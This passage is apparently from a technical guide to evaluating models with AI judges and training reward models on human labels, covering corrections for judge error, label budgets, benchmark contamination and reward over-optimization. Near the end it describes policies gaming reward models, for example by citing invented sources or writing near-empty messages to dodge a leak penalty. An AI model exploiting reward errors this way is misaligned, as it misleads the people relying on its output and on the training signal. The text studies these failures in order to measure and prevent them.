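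Nobody knows which answers are good until people have scored them. Labelling extra answers that the judge rejected would find bad ones quickly, but it would inflate the measured specificity, because bad answers that the judge accepted would be underrepresented. A builder who already has human-labelled answers can choose among them by score. Otherwise a random sample is safer, and here 200 random new answers would contain about 140 bad ones and 60 good ones, close to the recommended split.

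### When human labels alone do better

If the builder ignored the judge and had people score 200 random new answers, a 30% pass rate would have an interval of 24% to 36%. That is much narrower than the corrected judge's interval with the same number of labels.

Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is worth making. With a large random calibration set and unlimited judged answers, it beats human labels alone if

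θ(1 − θ) > [(1 − θ)s₀(1 − s₀) + θs₁(1 − s₁)] / (s₀ + s₁ − 1)²

The example judge doesn't meet this condition at any true rate. A judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 0.854 for both to meet it at some true rate. At 0.9 it meets the condition for true rates between 17% and 83%, and at 0.95 between 6% and 94%. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena met it, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closer ones. On AlpacaEval, another test of how well models follow instructions, GPT-4.1-mini met it.

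The Rogan-Gladen correction is therefore most useful when the builder already has a calibration set and can't get labels for the new answers. If new labels are available, there is a better way to combine them with the judge's grades.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, doesn't need the judge's sensitivity or specificity. People score a random sample of the new answers, and the builder subtracts the judge's average error on that sample from its pass rate on the rest:

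estimate = p_rest − (p_sample − h_sample)

Here p_rest and p_sample are the judge's pass rates on the unlabelled and labelled answers, and h_sample is the human pass rate on the labelled ones. Suppose people accept 33% of the sample, while the judge accepts 51% of the sample and 48% of the rest. The estimate is 48 − (51 − 33) = 30%. The judge's pass rate is 3 points higher on the sample than on the rest, which suggests that the sample was slightly better, so the builder lowers the human figure by 3 points.

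With a weak judge, a 3-point difference may be mostly noise. A tuned version, known as PPI++, makes only part of the adjustment:

estimate = h_sample + λ(p_rest − p_sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. When there are many unlabelled answers, the best λ is close to the covariance of the human and judge labels divided by the variance of the judge's labels. For the example judge, this λ is about 0.5, which gives an estimate of 31.5%.

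The expected margins of error for a true rate of 30%, with 200 random human labels and 10,000 other judged answers, are:

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | ±9.8 points |
| Human labels alone | ±6.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.4 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ±5.3 points |

The tuned version makes the 200 labels worth about 284 labels without a judge. The original version gains nothing here.

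Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. For pass-or-fail labels, the tuned version of prediction-powered inference reaches the lowest variance possible. They also tested the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and 10% of the votes as the human labels. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for tuned prediction-powered inference, 35 to 44 for the original version and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen.

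Even in the best of these results, the judges seem to have added no precision, since by the usual formula the 41 to 49 human votes alone would have given intervals of about 24 to 26 points. The judges were weak, with sensitivity and specificity adding up to between 1.14 and 1.46, where 1 is chance.

Prediction-powered inference also works for average grades, since the builder can subtract the judge's average error in the same way. Lee and colleagues extend Rogan-Gladen to several grades, but that requires estimating how often the judge mistakes each grade for each of the others. With six grades there are 30 such rates, and a rare grade may have only a few labels.

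### What has to stay the same

Prediction-powered inference requires the labelled answers to be a random sample of the answers under evaluation. The judge can then make any kind of mistake without biasing the result. The Rogan-Gladen correction allows the share of good answers to differ between the calibration set and the new set, but the judge's sensitivity and specificity must be the same in both.

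With the old 200 answers as the calibration set, prediction-powered inference would lower the new 48% to 42%, because the judge's pass rate on the old answers was 6 points too high. Rogan-Gladen correctly gives 30%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where half of the new answers were good and the share of good answers in the calibration set ranged from 25% to 75%. Rogan-Gladen stayed accurate, but prediction-powered inference was biased whenever the two shares differed.

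But a judge's error rates often change from one model to another. Suppose a new model's mistakes are harder to spot, and the judge's specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.5. If 30% of the model's answers are correct, the judge accepts 62% of all its answers, and the old calibration gives a corrected estimate of 53%.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) gives an extreme case. Suppose a judge marks answers to 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing them with its own, 80 of which are right. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. The judge passes A on 95 questions, the 80 that both got right and the 15 that both got wrong. It passes B on only 85, so the better model gets the lower score. The judge's sensitivity is 94% on A's answers and 84% on B's. The effect is less clear-cut in practice, but when Dorner and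 colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers, 79% of which were correct, as the key for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the order of the top ten models changed a great deal.

The builder also has to keep the judge's prompt and model version fixed, and the human labelers have to apply the same standard to both sets. Neither method can settle disputed reference labels, because both treat those labels as correct.

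### A limit on the saving

Dorner and colleagues asked how many human labels a judge could save under the best possible correction. They considered any method that gives an unbiased estimate from pass-or-fail labels on a random sample of answers. If r is the correlation between the human and judge labels, m human labels combined with the judge's labels can give an estimate at most as precise as one from m/(1 − r²) human labels alone, however many answers the judge scores.

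They then proved that r² is at most 0.5 if the judge's agreement with the true labels is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's own true score. In that case the judge can at most double the value of the human labels, saving half of them. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time, the example judge agrees with people on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 88% of the model's answers, so the limit applies. The actual gain is smaller, since r² is 0.24 here and 200 labels with the judge are worth about 264 without it.

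The same limit rules out any gain from the Rogan-Gladen correction. With unlimited judged answers and a random calibration set, its variance is (1 − r²)/r² times the variance of an estimate from human labels alone, so it reduces variance only when r² is above 0.5.

High agreement doesn't guarantee that a judge will save human labels. A judge that accepted 90% of this model's answers at random would agree with people on 82% of them and report the right pass rate, but r would be 0, so it would save no labels.

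In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that the possible gain was nearly always below a factor of two, and often well below it on MMLU. The exception came when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no labels increased the gain somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the gain rose slightly above a factor of two for Llama 3 70B but stayed below it for the stronger Claude 3.5.

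The limit doesn't apply if judging is much easier than answering, as it can be when people supply a correct reference answer. For prediction-powered inference, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model raises the limit from two to four. Developers are least likely to benefit when they evaluate a new model that may be better than any available judge.

### Correcting groups of answers separately

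A judge's error rates can also vary within one set of answers. Suppose its specificity is 0.8 on short answers and 0.6 on long ones, and the calibration set has equal numbers of bad answers of each length, for an overall specificity of 0.7. If 80% of a new model's answers are long and 30% of each length are good, the judge accepts 52.2%, and correcting with the overall specificity gives an estimate of 37% good. Lee and colleagues suggest correcting each group with its own error rates, then weighting the results by group size. This gives the correct 30%, but each group needs enough labels of its own.

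*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) groups answers by the judge's confidence. Within each group, it estimates the share of failures and the judge's error rates together, using the human labels to keep the error rates within a plausible range. Compared with the best existing method, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 23% on toxic comments and 30% on unsafe chatbot replies. The 30% reduction is roughly what 40% more labels would achieve. The gains were greatest with few labels, and were only about 9% without the grouping.

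This method reduces variance but adds some bias. If the builder fixes the error rates at wrong values, more data won't remove the bias. When failures are rare, the rate at which the judge wrongly flags good answers matters most. Shen and colleagues' proofs cover only fixed error rates, so the evidence for the ranges they used in practice is experimental.

These methods correct an overall rate but leave individual verdicts unchanged. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) describes CaLLM, a method for correcting verdicts on pairs of answers. Suppose a judge is 80% confident in the longer answer, but people prefer the longer answer in only 60% of such pairs. CaLLM learns to lower the judge's confidence in those cases, and can reverse the verdict if confidence falls below 50%. It looks for such patterns in a numerical representation of the two answers, so the builder doesn't have to list every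 group of pairs in advance.

On five preference datasets, CaLLM reduced the largest calibration errors linked to answer position, length and model family by a median of 64%, 60% and 46% respectively. The judge's accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average. Naming the groups reduced the errors further. But the method needs many labels. The remaining position error was 2.8% on a dataset with 73,900 comparisons and 13.4% on MT-Bench, which has 709. The method's guarantees are also weaker for rare groups, and it can't correct a pattern that the representation doesn't capture.

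### Choosing the number of labels

For a builder who can label some of the new answers, tuned prediction-powered inference is the best default. The number of labels depends on the margin of error and on how closely the judge's labels follow people's:

1. Choose a margin of error h and calculate how many labels would be enough without a judge: 1.96²θ(1 − θ)/h². For a true rate near 30% and a margin of 5 points, this is 323. If the rate is unknown, use 50%, which gives the largest number.

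2. Draw about 100 answers at random from the set under evaluation and have people score them without seeing the judge's grades. These labels count towards the total.

3. Run the judge on all the answers and calculate r on the labelled ones. With many judged answers, the number of labels needed falls to about (1 − r²) times the first figure. For the example judge, r is 0.55 and the number is 225.

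4. Allow for error in the pilot. With 100 answers, a measured r of 0.55 is compatible with anything from about 0.40 to 0.67, or 272 to 177 labels, so it is safer to plan for about 270. If r is below 0.3, the judge saves less than a tenth of the labels and may not be worth using for this purpose.

5. Repeat the calculation for every model or group that needs its own result. If two models each have a margin of 5 points from separate samples, the margin for the difference between them is about 7.

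6. Collect the remaining labels at random and calculate the interval from all of them. If it is too wide, add another random batch. The decision to stop should depend on the width of the interval, not on whether the result is welcome.

A builder who wants to reuse the calibration set on later models needs far more labels. With the example judge and 10,000 judged answers, the Rogan-Gladen correction needs about 830 random labels to get the same 5-point margin at 30%. Each later model also needs a fresh sample to check that the error rates still hold. A small sample will catch only large changes, because a specificity of 0.7 measured on 35 bad answers has a margin of about 15 points.

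## Training a reward model or a judge on human scores

Correcting a judge's pass rate does not change the judge. A developer can also train a judge or a reward model on human scores, but must first split the benchmark into training and test sets so that the test labels stay independent of the training data.

### Dividing the data

Suppose four answers to one prompt, A, B, C and D, have mean human scores of 4.7, 4.0, 4.0 and 2.3. If the builder turns these scores into pairs and splits the pairs at random, "A beats B" and "B beats D" may land in the training set and "A beats D" in the test set. A model that has learned the first two will get the third right, even if it has learned nothing that applies to a new prompt. Splitting by answer is little better, because the model may learn from A what a good answer to this prompt contains. All answers to a prompt should go into the same set, along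 with those to close rewordings of the prompt and other turns of the same conversation.

The builder needs a validation set, separate from the training and test sets, for choosing settings such as how long to train. Choosing among ten versions by their test scores would favour whichever version happened to suit the test items.

Training and test data can also be split by date. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of short stories from Reddit, uses stories posted before 2023 for training and later ones for testing. The later stories were also less likely to be in the original training data of the models it compared. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) describes a reward-model benchmark that takes some of its test items from the validation sets of public datasets, because developers normally leave those out of training. That lowers the risk of overlap, but nobody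 can rule it out for models whose training data are secret.

If any public data goes into training, the builder should search it for the test prompts, usually by looking for runs of words that appear in both. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), searches for eight-word runs found prompts from TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, in the preference dataset UltraFeedback, and prompts from safety evaluations in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Such searches can also flag unrelated prompts that share only a stock phrase. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a narrower rule, which counts a match between prompts that aren't exact copies only if they also share something specific, such as a quoted title or a named person. This rule removed 27 of 12,999 training prompts.

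Zhilin Wang (2025) points out in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* that word matching can miss a paraphrased prompt or a multiple-choice question with its options reordered.

### Leaked items and RewardBench

Suppose a reward model picks the better answer in 80% of pairs it hasn't seen, but 200 of the 1,000 test pairs were in its training data. If it has memorized those 200, it scores 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 100% = 84% on the test. A model that trained on none of the test pairs and scores 82% ranks lower, even though it is more accurate on unseen pairs.

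RewardBench, the first benchmark for reward models, has 2,985 items, each with a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. A reward model gets an item right by giving the better answer the higher reward. In 2024, a model from the company Skywork AI led the leaderboard. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained it on about 80,000 preference pairs from public datasets (*Skywork-Reward*, 2024).

The training data overlapped with the benchmark. Nathan Lambert reported in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination* that 673 RewardBench prompts shared a run of at least seven words with a training prompt. Of these, 530 were mathematics or programming problems. The 673 prompts matched 5,402 training prompts, more than nine tenths of which came from a dataset in which Llama 3.1 405B had written both the prompts and the answers. Lambert thinks Meta probably trained Llama on some of the benchmark's prompts, which the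 model then reproduced. Developers should therefore check synthetic data for overlaps too.

In this case, the overlap doesn't seem to have inflated the scores. When Liu and colleagues removed the matching pairs from the Llama dataset and retrained, accuracy rose from 92.5% to 93.1% for their smaller model and from 93.8% to 94.3% for the larger one. They suspect many of the removed pairs reflected preferences that differ from RewardBench's. The overlap probably also gave the models little help because the training data paired RewardBench's prompts with Llama's own answers and so didn't reveal which of the benchmark's answers was better. A builder who finds an overlap can test for inflation directly by reporting accuracy separately on the matched and unmatched items.

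### Turning scores into pairs

The four scores from the earlier example give five ordered pairs: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over D and C over D. B and C are tied. The builder can drop the tie or, like Christiano and colleagues, split its weight evenly, which trains the model to give both answers the same reward.

The five pairs aren't equally reliable. Suppose three raters scored each answer and a single rater's error has a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The difference between two means then has a standard error of 0.8 × √(2/3), or about 0.65. Without other information, a gap of 0.7 between A and B implies about an 86% chance that A is better. The gap of 1.7 between B and D implies a more than 99% chance that B is better. The builder can leave out pairs with small gaps, give them less weight or collect more scores for them. But leaving them out of the test set would make a reward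 model look better than it is, because they are the hardest pairs.

Without weighting, a few prompts with many answers could dominate the training, because ten answers to one prompt yield up to 45 pairs, while two answers yield only one.

Pairs made from scores also lose information that raters would give if asked directly which answer is better. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2024), raters scored two answers separately, then said which was better and by how much. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Pairs made from scores also gave disappointing results as training data in early experiments. The tie between B and C may therefore hide a real preference. JudgmentBench likewise found differences in attorneys' preferences that did not appear in their rubric scores.

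Wang and colleagues had three to five raters compare each pair, with no option to call a tie. They kept the three most similar votes for each pair, then dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those votes were far apart and another 22% whose average rounded to zero. This left 6,766 training pairs and 352 validation pairs. Weighted kappa rose from 0.49 to 0.88, as it was bound to once they removed the votes that disagreed, so 0.49 is the better guide to how far people agree on such pairs.

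### The Bradley-Terry loss and regression

Most reward models learn from pairs through the Bradley-Terry loss. Let r₁ be the reward for the answer that raters preferred and r₂ the reward for the other. The model's probability for the raters' choice, and the loss that training tries to reduce, are

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

loss = −log p

If the model gives two responses rewards of 1.2 and 0.4, the gap is 0.8, the predicted probability p that the first is preferred is 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. Training widens the gap, with a gradient proportional to 1 − p, which is 0.31 here. If one step raises the first reward by 0.03 and lowers the second by 0.03, p rises to 0.70 and the loss falls to 0.35.

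If the raters had preferred the other answer, the loss would be 1.17 and the force 0.69, more than twice as strong. So a wrong label on a pair the model already ranks correctly has more influence than a right one.

The basic loss treats A's narrow win over B and its clear win over D the same way. Two variants use the strength of the preference, m, which might be 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better". The margin version subtracts m from the gap before calculating p, and the scaled version multiplies the loss by m. With m = 2, the loss for the example pair becomes 1.46 with the margin and 0.74 with scaling.

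Regression trains the model to predict the human scores, usually by minimizing the squared error. If answer A has a score of 4.7 and the model predicts 4.1, the squared error is (4.7 − 4.1)² = 0.36. Ties need no special treatment, and the predictions are on the same scale as the human scores, so a developer could keep every answer with a predicted score above 4. Bradley-Terry rewards have meaning only relative to one another, and those from the best model that Wang and colleagues trained ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench answers. However, a harsh rater lowers the scores that regression learns from, but doesn't change a preference if they are equally harsh on both answers.

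### Comparing the methods on matched data

Earlier comparisons of the two methods had used different data for each. Wang and colleagues had scores and preferences for the same answers, and trained every model from Llama 3.1 70B. Their results on RewardBench were:

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness scores | 93.0% |
| Bradley-Terry, basic | 91.5% |
| Bradley-Terry, margin | 91.5% |
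| Bradley-Terry, scaled | 92.7% |
| Regression first, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7% |

The best regression model and the best pure Bradley-Terry model differ by only 0.3 points, which is too little to tell which is better on 2,985 items. Wang and colleagues concluded that the choice between scores and preferences matters little as long as training uses everything the raters reported, including how strongly they preferred an answer. Using both kinds of data worked best, but its 0.7-point lead over regression alone is also small.

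Later work has found little to gain from changing the loss. In 2024, Liu and colleagues compared basic Bradley-Terry with seven alternatives, which did not include the scaled version. Basic Bradley-Terry scored 93.8%, and the alternatives scored between 87.6% and 93.7%. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared reward models built on the same 27-billion-parameter model across seven benchmarks. Every variant with a modified loss had a lower average score than the original, although they caution that this may not hold for other models.

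The source of the labels can make a bigger difference. Wang and colleagues compared their best model with Skywork's on the harder chat items in RewardBench. The two models scored within 2.2 points of each other on items labelled by people, but Skywork's scored 11 to 19 points higher on those labelled by GPT-4. Skywork's training data included GPT-4's judgements. A benchmark with AI labels can favour a reward model trained on the same AI's labels, even if the benchmark and the training data share no items.

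### Generative reward models

A generative reward model is a language model trained to output its verdict as text, usually after writing out its reasoning. It works like an AI judge, except that it has been trained on human labels. A person can check the written reasoning, but it may take hundreds of tokens to generate, while a Bradley-Terry or regression model needs only about as much computation as generating one token.

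The simplest way to train a judge is to have it imitate written judgements. Wang and colleagues trained a model on their raters' written explanations for each preference. It scored 88.1% on RewardBench, while a model trained to output only the verdict scored 90.0%. They suggest that a model may learn the reasons for a preference better by itself than from people's explanations, but caution that they had only about 6,600 examples and that the explanations followed no set format.

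Reinforcement learning can train a judge model without human explanations. The model writes a judgement, a program extracts the verdict, and the model receives a reward if the verdict matches the human label. Over many attempts, reasoning that leads to correct verdicts becomes more common. Since the reward depends only on the verdict, the model can receive full reward for a correct verdict even if its reasoning is bad.

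In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a generative reward model this way to judge messages that AI agents write on a user's behalf. Raters had compared two messages for each task, marked whether each leaked private information or left out something the task needed, and explained their choice. The researchers converted each preference to a number from −2 to 2 and rewarded the model for giving a verdict close to the raters' average. If three raters gave +2, +1 and −1, the target would be 0.67, so a verdict of +1 would receive a higher reward than one of −1. The researchers also rewarded the model for agreeing with the raters about leaks, and showed it each pair in both orders so that it couldn't increase its reward by favouring a position.

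Training on 1,150 pairs raised the accuracy of three small models at predicting the raters' choice from 43–52% to 77–83%. The test set had only 200 pairs, so each figure has a margin of error of five to seven points.

### Annotations in the prompt or in the weights

Tamber and colleagues also tried leaving the judge untrained. For each training prompt, they gave it the two messages that people had compared, along with the raters' labels and explanations, and had it compare new messages written for the same task. They then trained policies with each kind of reward. The table shows the share of messages on the test tasks that neither leaked private information nor left out anything important:

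| Policy | Before training | Trained reward model | Annotations in the judge's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.9% | 25.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 18.4% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 19.1% | 26.1% | 32.6% |

Keeping the annotations in the prompt worked better than training a reward model on them for all three policies, but the two methods didn't receive the same information. The trained reward model learned only from the preferences and leak labels. Tamber and colleagues withheld the labels for missing information because they considered the messages marked this way, about 17% of the total, too few to learn from. Policies trained with this reward model left out something important in 59% to 62% of their messages, compared with 49% to 52% when the annotations were in the prompt. To show that annotations work better in the prompt than in the weights, the researchers would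 have to give both methods the same labels and explanations.

The evaluation may also favour the prompt method. The final judges, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had the raters' annotations for the test tasks in their prompts. A policy trained against a judge with the same design may have learned to satisfy such judges in addition to the raters.

The annotations clearly helped, since the same untrained models made the policies worse when they judged without annotations. Annotations also brought stronger judges closer to careful human labels. On 30 tasks that the researchers had labelled themselves, four judges' average kappa for leaks rose from 0.45 without annotations to 0.54 when the judges saw the raters' annotations for the other message written for the same task. The raters' majority vote reached 0.62.

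The drawback is that people have to annotate every training prompt. A trained reward model can score answers to prompts that no rater has seen, so it suits a developer who has many more prompts than labels.

### One benchmark for training and testing

FairBotBench is a set of conversations between customers and shopping chatbots. Three raters scored each reply from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026) used the benchmark both to train AI judges, on 9,615 turns, and to test them, on another 1,941.

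A language model converts each word or part of a word in its prompt into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The researchers placed 32 extra vectors in front of the prompt and trained only these, leaving the judges' own weights unchanged. They trained the vectors to make the model more likely to output the raters' mean score, rounded to a whole number. For Llama 3.1 8B, that means adjusting about 131,000 numbers instead of 8 billion. A developer can store a separate set of vectors for each criterion and use them all with one copy of the model.

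Janusko and colleagues tested four models on the three criteria, and training improved agreement with the raters in all 12 combinations. Some gains were very large because the untrained judges agreed so poorly with the raters. For Qwen 3.5 0.8B, Krippendorff's alpha on bias rose from −0.76 to 0.75. Llama 3.1 8B seems to have partly inverted the toxicity scale, since reversing its grades raised its alpha from −0.54 to 0.39.

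Replacing the short rubric with the raters' full guidelines raised Qwen 3.5 9B's alpha on toxicity from −0.40 to 0.76 without any training. The trained vectors did better still, and their lead over the full guidelines is a better measure of what training adds than their lead over the short rubric. Qwen 3.5 9B with trained vectors also beat GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra on all three criteria, but the GPT models had only the short rubric.

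The headline results are also biased upward by selection. The researchers started the vectors either at random or from the words of an instruction, and reported whichever version did better on the test set. If two versions are equally good and their scores vary with a standard deviation of s, the higher score will exceed the true value by 0.56s on average. Across repeated training runs, s was at most 0.015 for Qwen 3.5 9B, so the bias is less than 0.01. For Llama 3.2 1B, s was as high as 0.09, so the bias could be about 0.05. A bias of that size is far too small to explain the largest gains, but it could decide a close comparison with another judge. Choosing the version on, say, 1,000 turns set aside from the training data would have avoided the problem.

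Repeated runs confirmed the improvement in most cases. The main exception was Llama 3.2 1B on bias, where randomly initialized vectors gave unstable results. The toxicity vectors also improved all four models on ToxiGen, a separate set of 940 texts, although the best alpha there was only 0.62. A developer who applies such a judge to a different kind of text still needs some human scores for that kind of text.

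### Training on reader votes

LitBench has far more data, but its labels are less direct. Fein and colleagues paired stories written for the same Reddit prompt and labeled the one with more upvotes as better. They used 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing. The best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes on 73% of test pairs. After training, a Bradley-Terry model with 8 billion parameters and a generative reward model with 7 billion both reached 78%. Training the generative model to write out its reasoning first, using explanations from GPT-4.1, lowered its accuracy to 72%.

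Upvotes depend on more than quality. An older story has had longer to collect them, so Fein and colleagues kept only pairs in which the story with more votes was also the newer one. The longer story won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. A small model did worse when trained on either of two larger sets with fewer filters, of 395,000 and 1.03 million pairs. Accuracy levelled off at 65% without the rule about posting times and at 70% without the length balancing.

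The trained Bradley-Terry model's success on past votes carried over only weakly to new stories. The researchers had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then asked crowd workers to compare the stories the model ranked best and worst. The workers chose the top-ranked story 56.4% of the time, a small margin for stories from opposite ends of a ranking of 64. The model had been trained on stories written by people rather than AI, and the crowd workers may also have had different tastes from Reddit's readers.

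### Human labels that guide machine labels

For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues used a smaller set of human labels to guide AI judges through millions of public preference pairs. The process starts with people checking pairs under a strict protocol. They can use search engines and AI tools, but must make the final decision themselves. It then repeats these steps:

1. Train a reward model on the machine-labelled pairs and test it on the human-labelled ones.

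2. Find unlabelled pairs that resemble its mistakes. For each human-labelled pair that the model gets wrong, the process retrieves up to eight similar ones. If the model gets a pair right with probability p, the number is 8(1 − p), rounded up, so one pair for p = 0.9 and four for p = 0.6.

3. Have several AI judges label the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in their prompts.

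Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. The researchers then used the resulting reward models and the AI judges to filter and relabel the rest without further human work, which brought the total to 26 million.

In the first round, adding pairs that AI judges alone had filtered raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while adding pairs that people had filtered raised it by 2.3. Putting human-labelled examples in the AI judges' prompts raised the score by 0.9 points compared with plain machine labelling.

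In a separate test, people who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the score by 0.4 points. When they also had guidelines for each pair, search engines and AI tools, they improved it by 3.2 points. The smaller gain may be noise, since the sets of pairs that the researchers compared could differ by up to 0.6 points on their own. The 3.2-point gain is too large to be noise, and it suggests that a builder with a fixed budget should spend some of it on helping raters check the answers.

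Careful selection also mattered more than volume. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs barely helped. About 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

Some of the final results may be inflated. Zhilin Wang, who develops competing reward models at NVIDIA, tested five Skywork models on 154 knowledge questions from JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult answer pairs. The questions end with an instruction to repeat the letter of the answer five times. When Wang removed the instruction and the repeated letters, the strongest model's accuracy fell from 80.5% to 66.9%, while the other four lost only 4.6 to 5.9 points. The strongest model had probably learned something specific to the benchmark's format. Wang acknowledges that this doesn't prove that test items leaked into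 the training data. Skywork had not released the data needed to check.

### How much data each method needs

The studies give a rough idea of how many labels are enough to be useful:

| Method | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Annotations in a judge's prompt | 1,150 pairs, with two or three raters for most | Best of the rewards tested in *PrivacyAlign* |
| Generative reward model | The same 1,150 pairs | 77% to 83% accuracy on similar tasks |
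| Learned prompt vectors | 9,615 scored replies | Better agreement in all 12 combinations |
| Bradley-Terry, general use | 6,766 filtered pairs | 92.7% on RewardBench with a 70-billion-parameter model |
| Bradley-Terry, stories | 43,827 pairs | 78% agreement with reader votes |
| Machine labelling guided by people | 26 million pairs, mostly machine-labelled | Highest average among open reward models on seven benchmarks |

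These are the amounts that researchers happened to have, and smaller sets might have worked as well. A builder can test this by training on a quarter, a half and all of the training set and comparing accuracy on the validation set. If accuracy is still rising with the full set, more labels will probably help. If it has levelled off, better labels or a stronger base model are more promising.

Suppose a benchmark has 3,000 prompts, each with one labelled pair, split into 2,100 for training, 300 for validation and 600 for testing. At 80% accuracy, 600 test pairs give a margin of error of about 3 points, which is enough to detect a large improvement but not to separate two similar models. The 2,100 training pairs should be enough to supply annotations for a judge's prompt, and probably enough to train prompt vectors or a reward model for one narrow task if the base model is already capable. They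 are a weak basis for a general reward model, since even the 6,766 pairs in *HelpSteer2-Preference* were what remained after heavy filtering. A few thousand carefully checked pairs may be more valuable as examples and tests for machine labelling.

### The objective for training the policy

Averaged over prompts and answers, the total reward from the first section becomes the objective for training the policy:

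maximize E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is again the policy and π₀ the starting model, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of the log term in the earlier formula. For a single prompt, the policy that maximizes this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose the starting model gives an answer with a reward of 0.4 90% of the time and an answer with a reward of 1.2 the other 10%. With β = 1, the best policy gives the second answer 20% of the time. This rises to 45% with β = 0.4 and 99.7% with β = 0.1. A low β therefore lets the policy exploit even small errors in the reward model, which is called over-optimization and is discussed in the next section.

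Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A β that suits a regression model with scores from 0 to 4 may therefore be far too low for a Bradley-Terry model whose rewards span 36 points, so the developer has to choose β again for each reward model.

The training algorithm also affects how close the policy gets to this optimum. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B twice with the same reward model, once using PPO and once using REINFORCE. On Arena-Hard, which GPT-4-Turbo judged, the model scored 55.7 before training, 58.6 after PPO and 85.0 after REINFORCE. Its answers also became 27% longer with REINFORCE. The researchers warn that the judge was weaker than some of the models it graded.

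The penalty for drifting doesn't prevent every bad shortcut. In *PrivacyAlign*, a model could avoid leaking anything by writing an almost empty message, so Tamber and colleagues subtracted up to 4 points from a message's reward if it was shorter than half the average length of the two messages that people had compared.

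## Whether a higher benchmark score gives a better reward model

A benchmark tests a reward model on answers collected before training began. During training, the policy writes new answers and can learn to produce ones that the reward model overrates. Such answers can be too rare in the benchmark to affect the score much.

### Why rare mistakes matter

Suppose one in 1,000 of a policy's answers cites a convincing but invented source, and the reward model gives these answers its highest rewards. A benchmark with 500 pairs of the policy's answers would contain about one of them, which would lower the reward model's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the answer with the highest reward out of n, picks an invented source whenever the sample contains one:

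| Answers sampled (n) | Chance of picking an invented source |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 16 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

Reinforcement learning can make answers with invented sources even more common. If these answers earn 1 point more than all the others and β is 0.1, they make up 96% of the best policy's answers, according to the formula in the previous section, even though the reward model's benchmark accuracy hasn't changed.

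### Over-optimization

Over-optimization means training a policy against a reward model for so long that the reward keeps rising while true quality falls. Measuring it takes many human labels, because people have to rate the policy's answers at every stage. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a large "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and used the gold model to measure true quality.

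True quality first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's reward kept climbing. The researchers described the curve with d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is 1.4 for n = 16 and 2.4 for n = 1,000. True quality, measured from the starting policy's average, followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

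reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the training penalty. In the best-of-n formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

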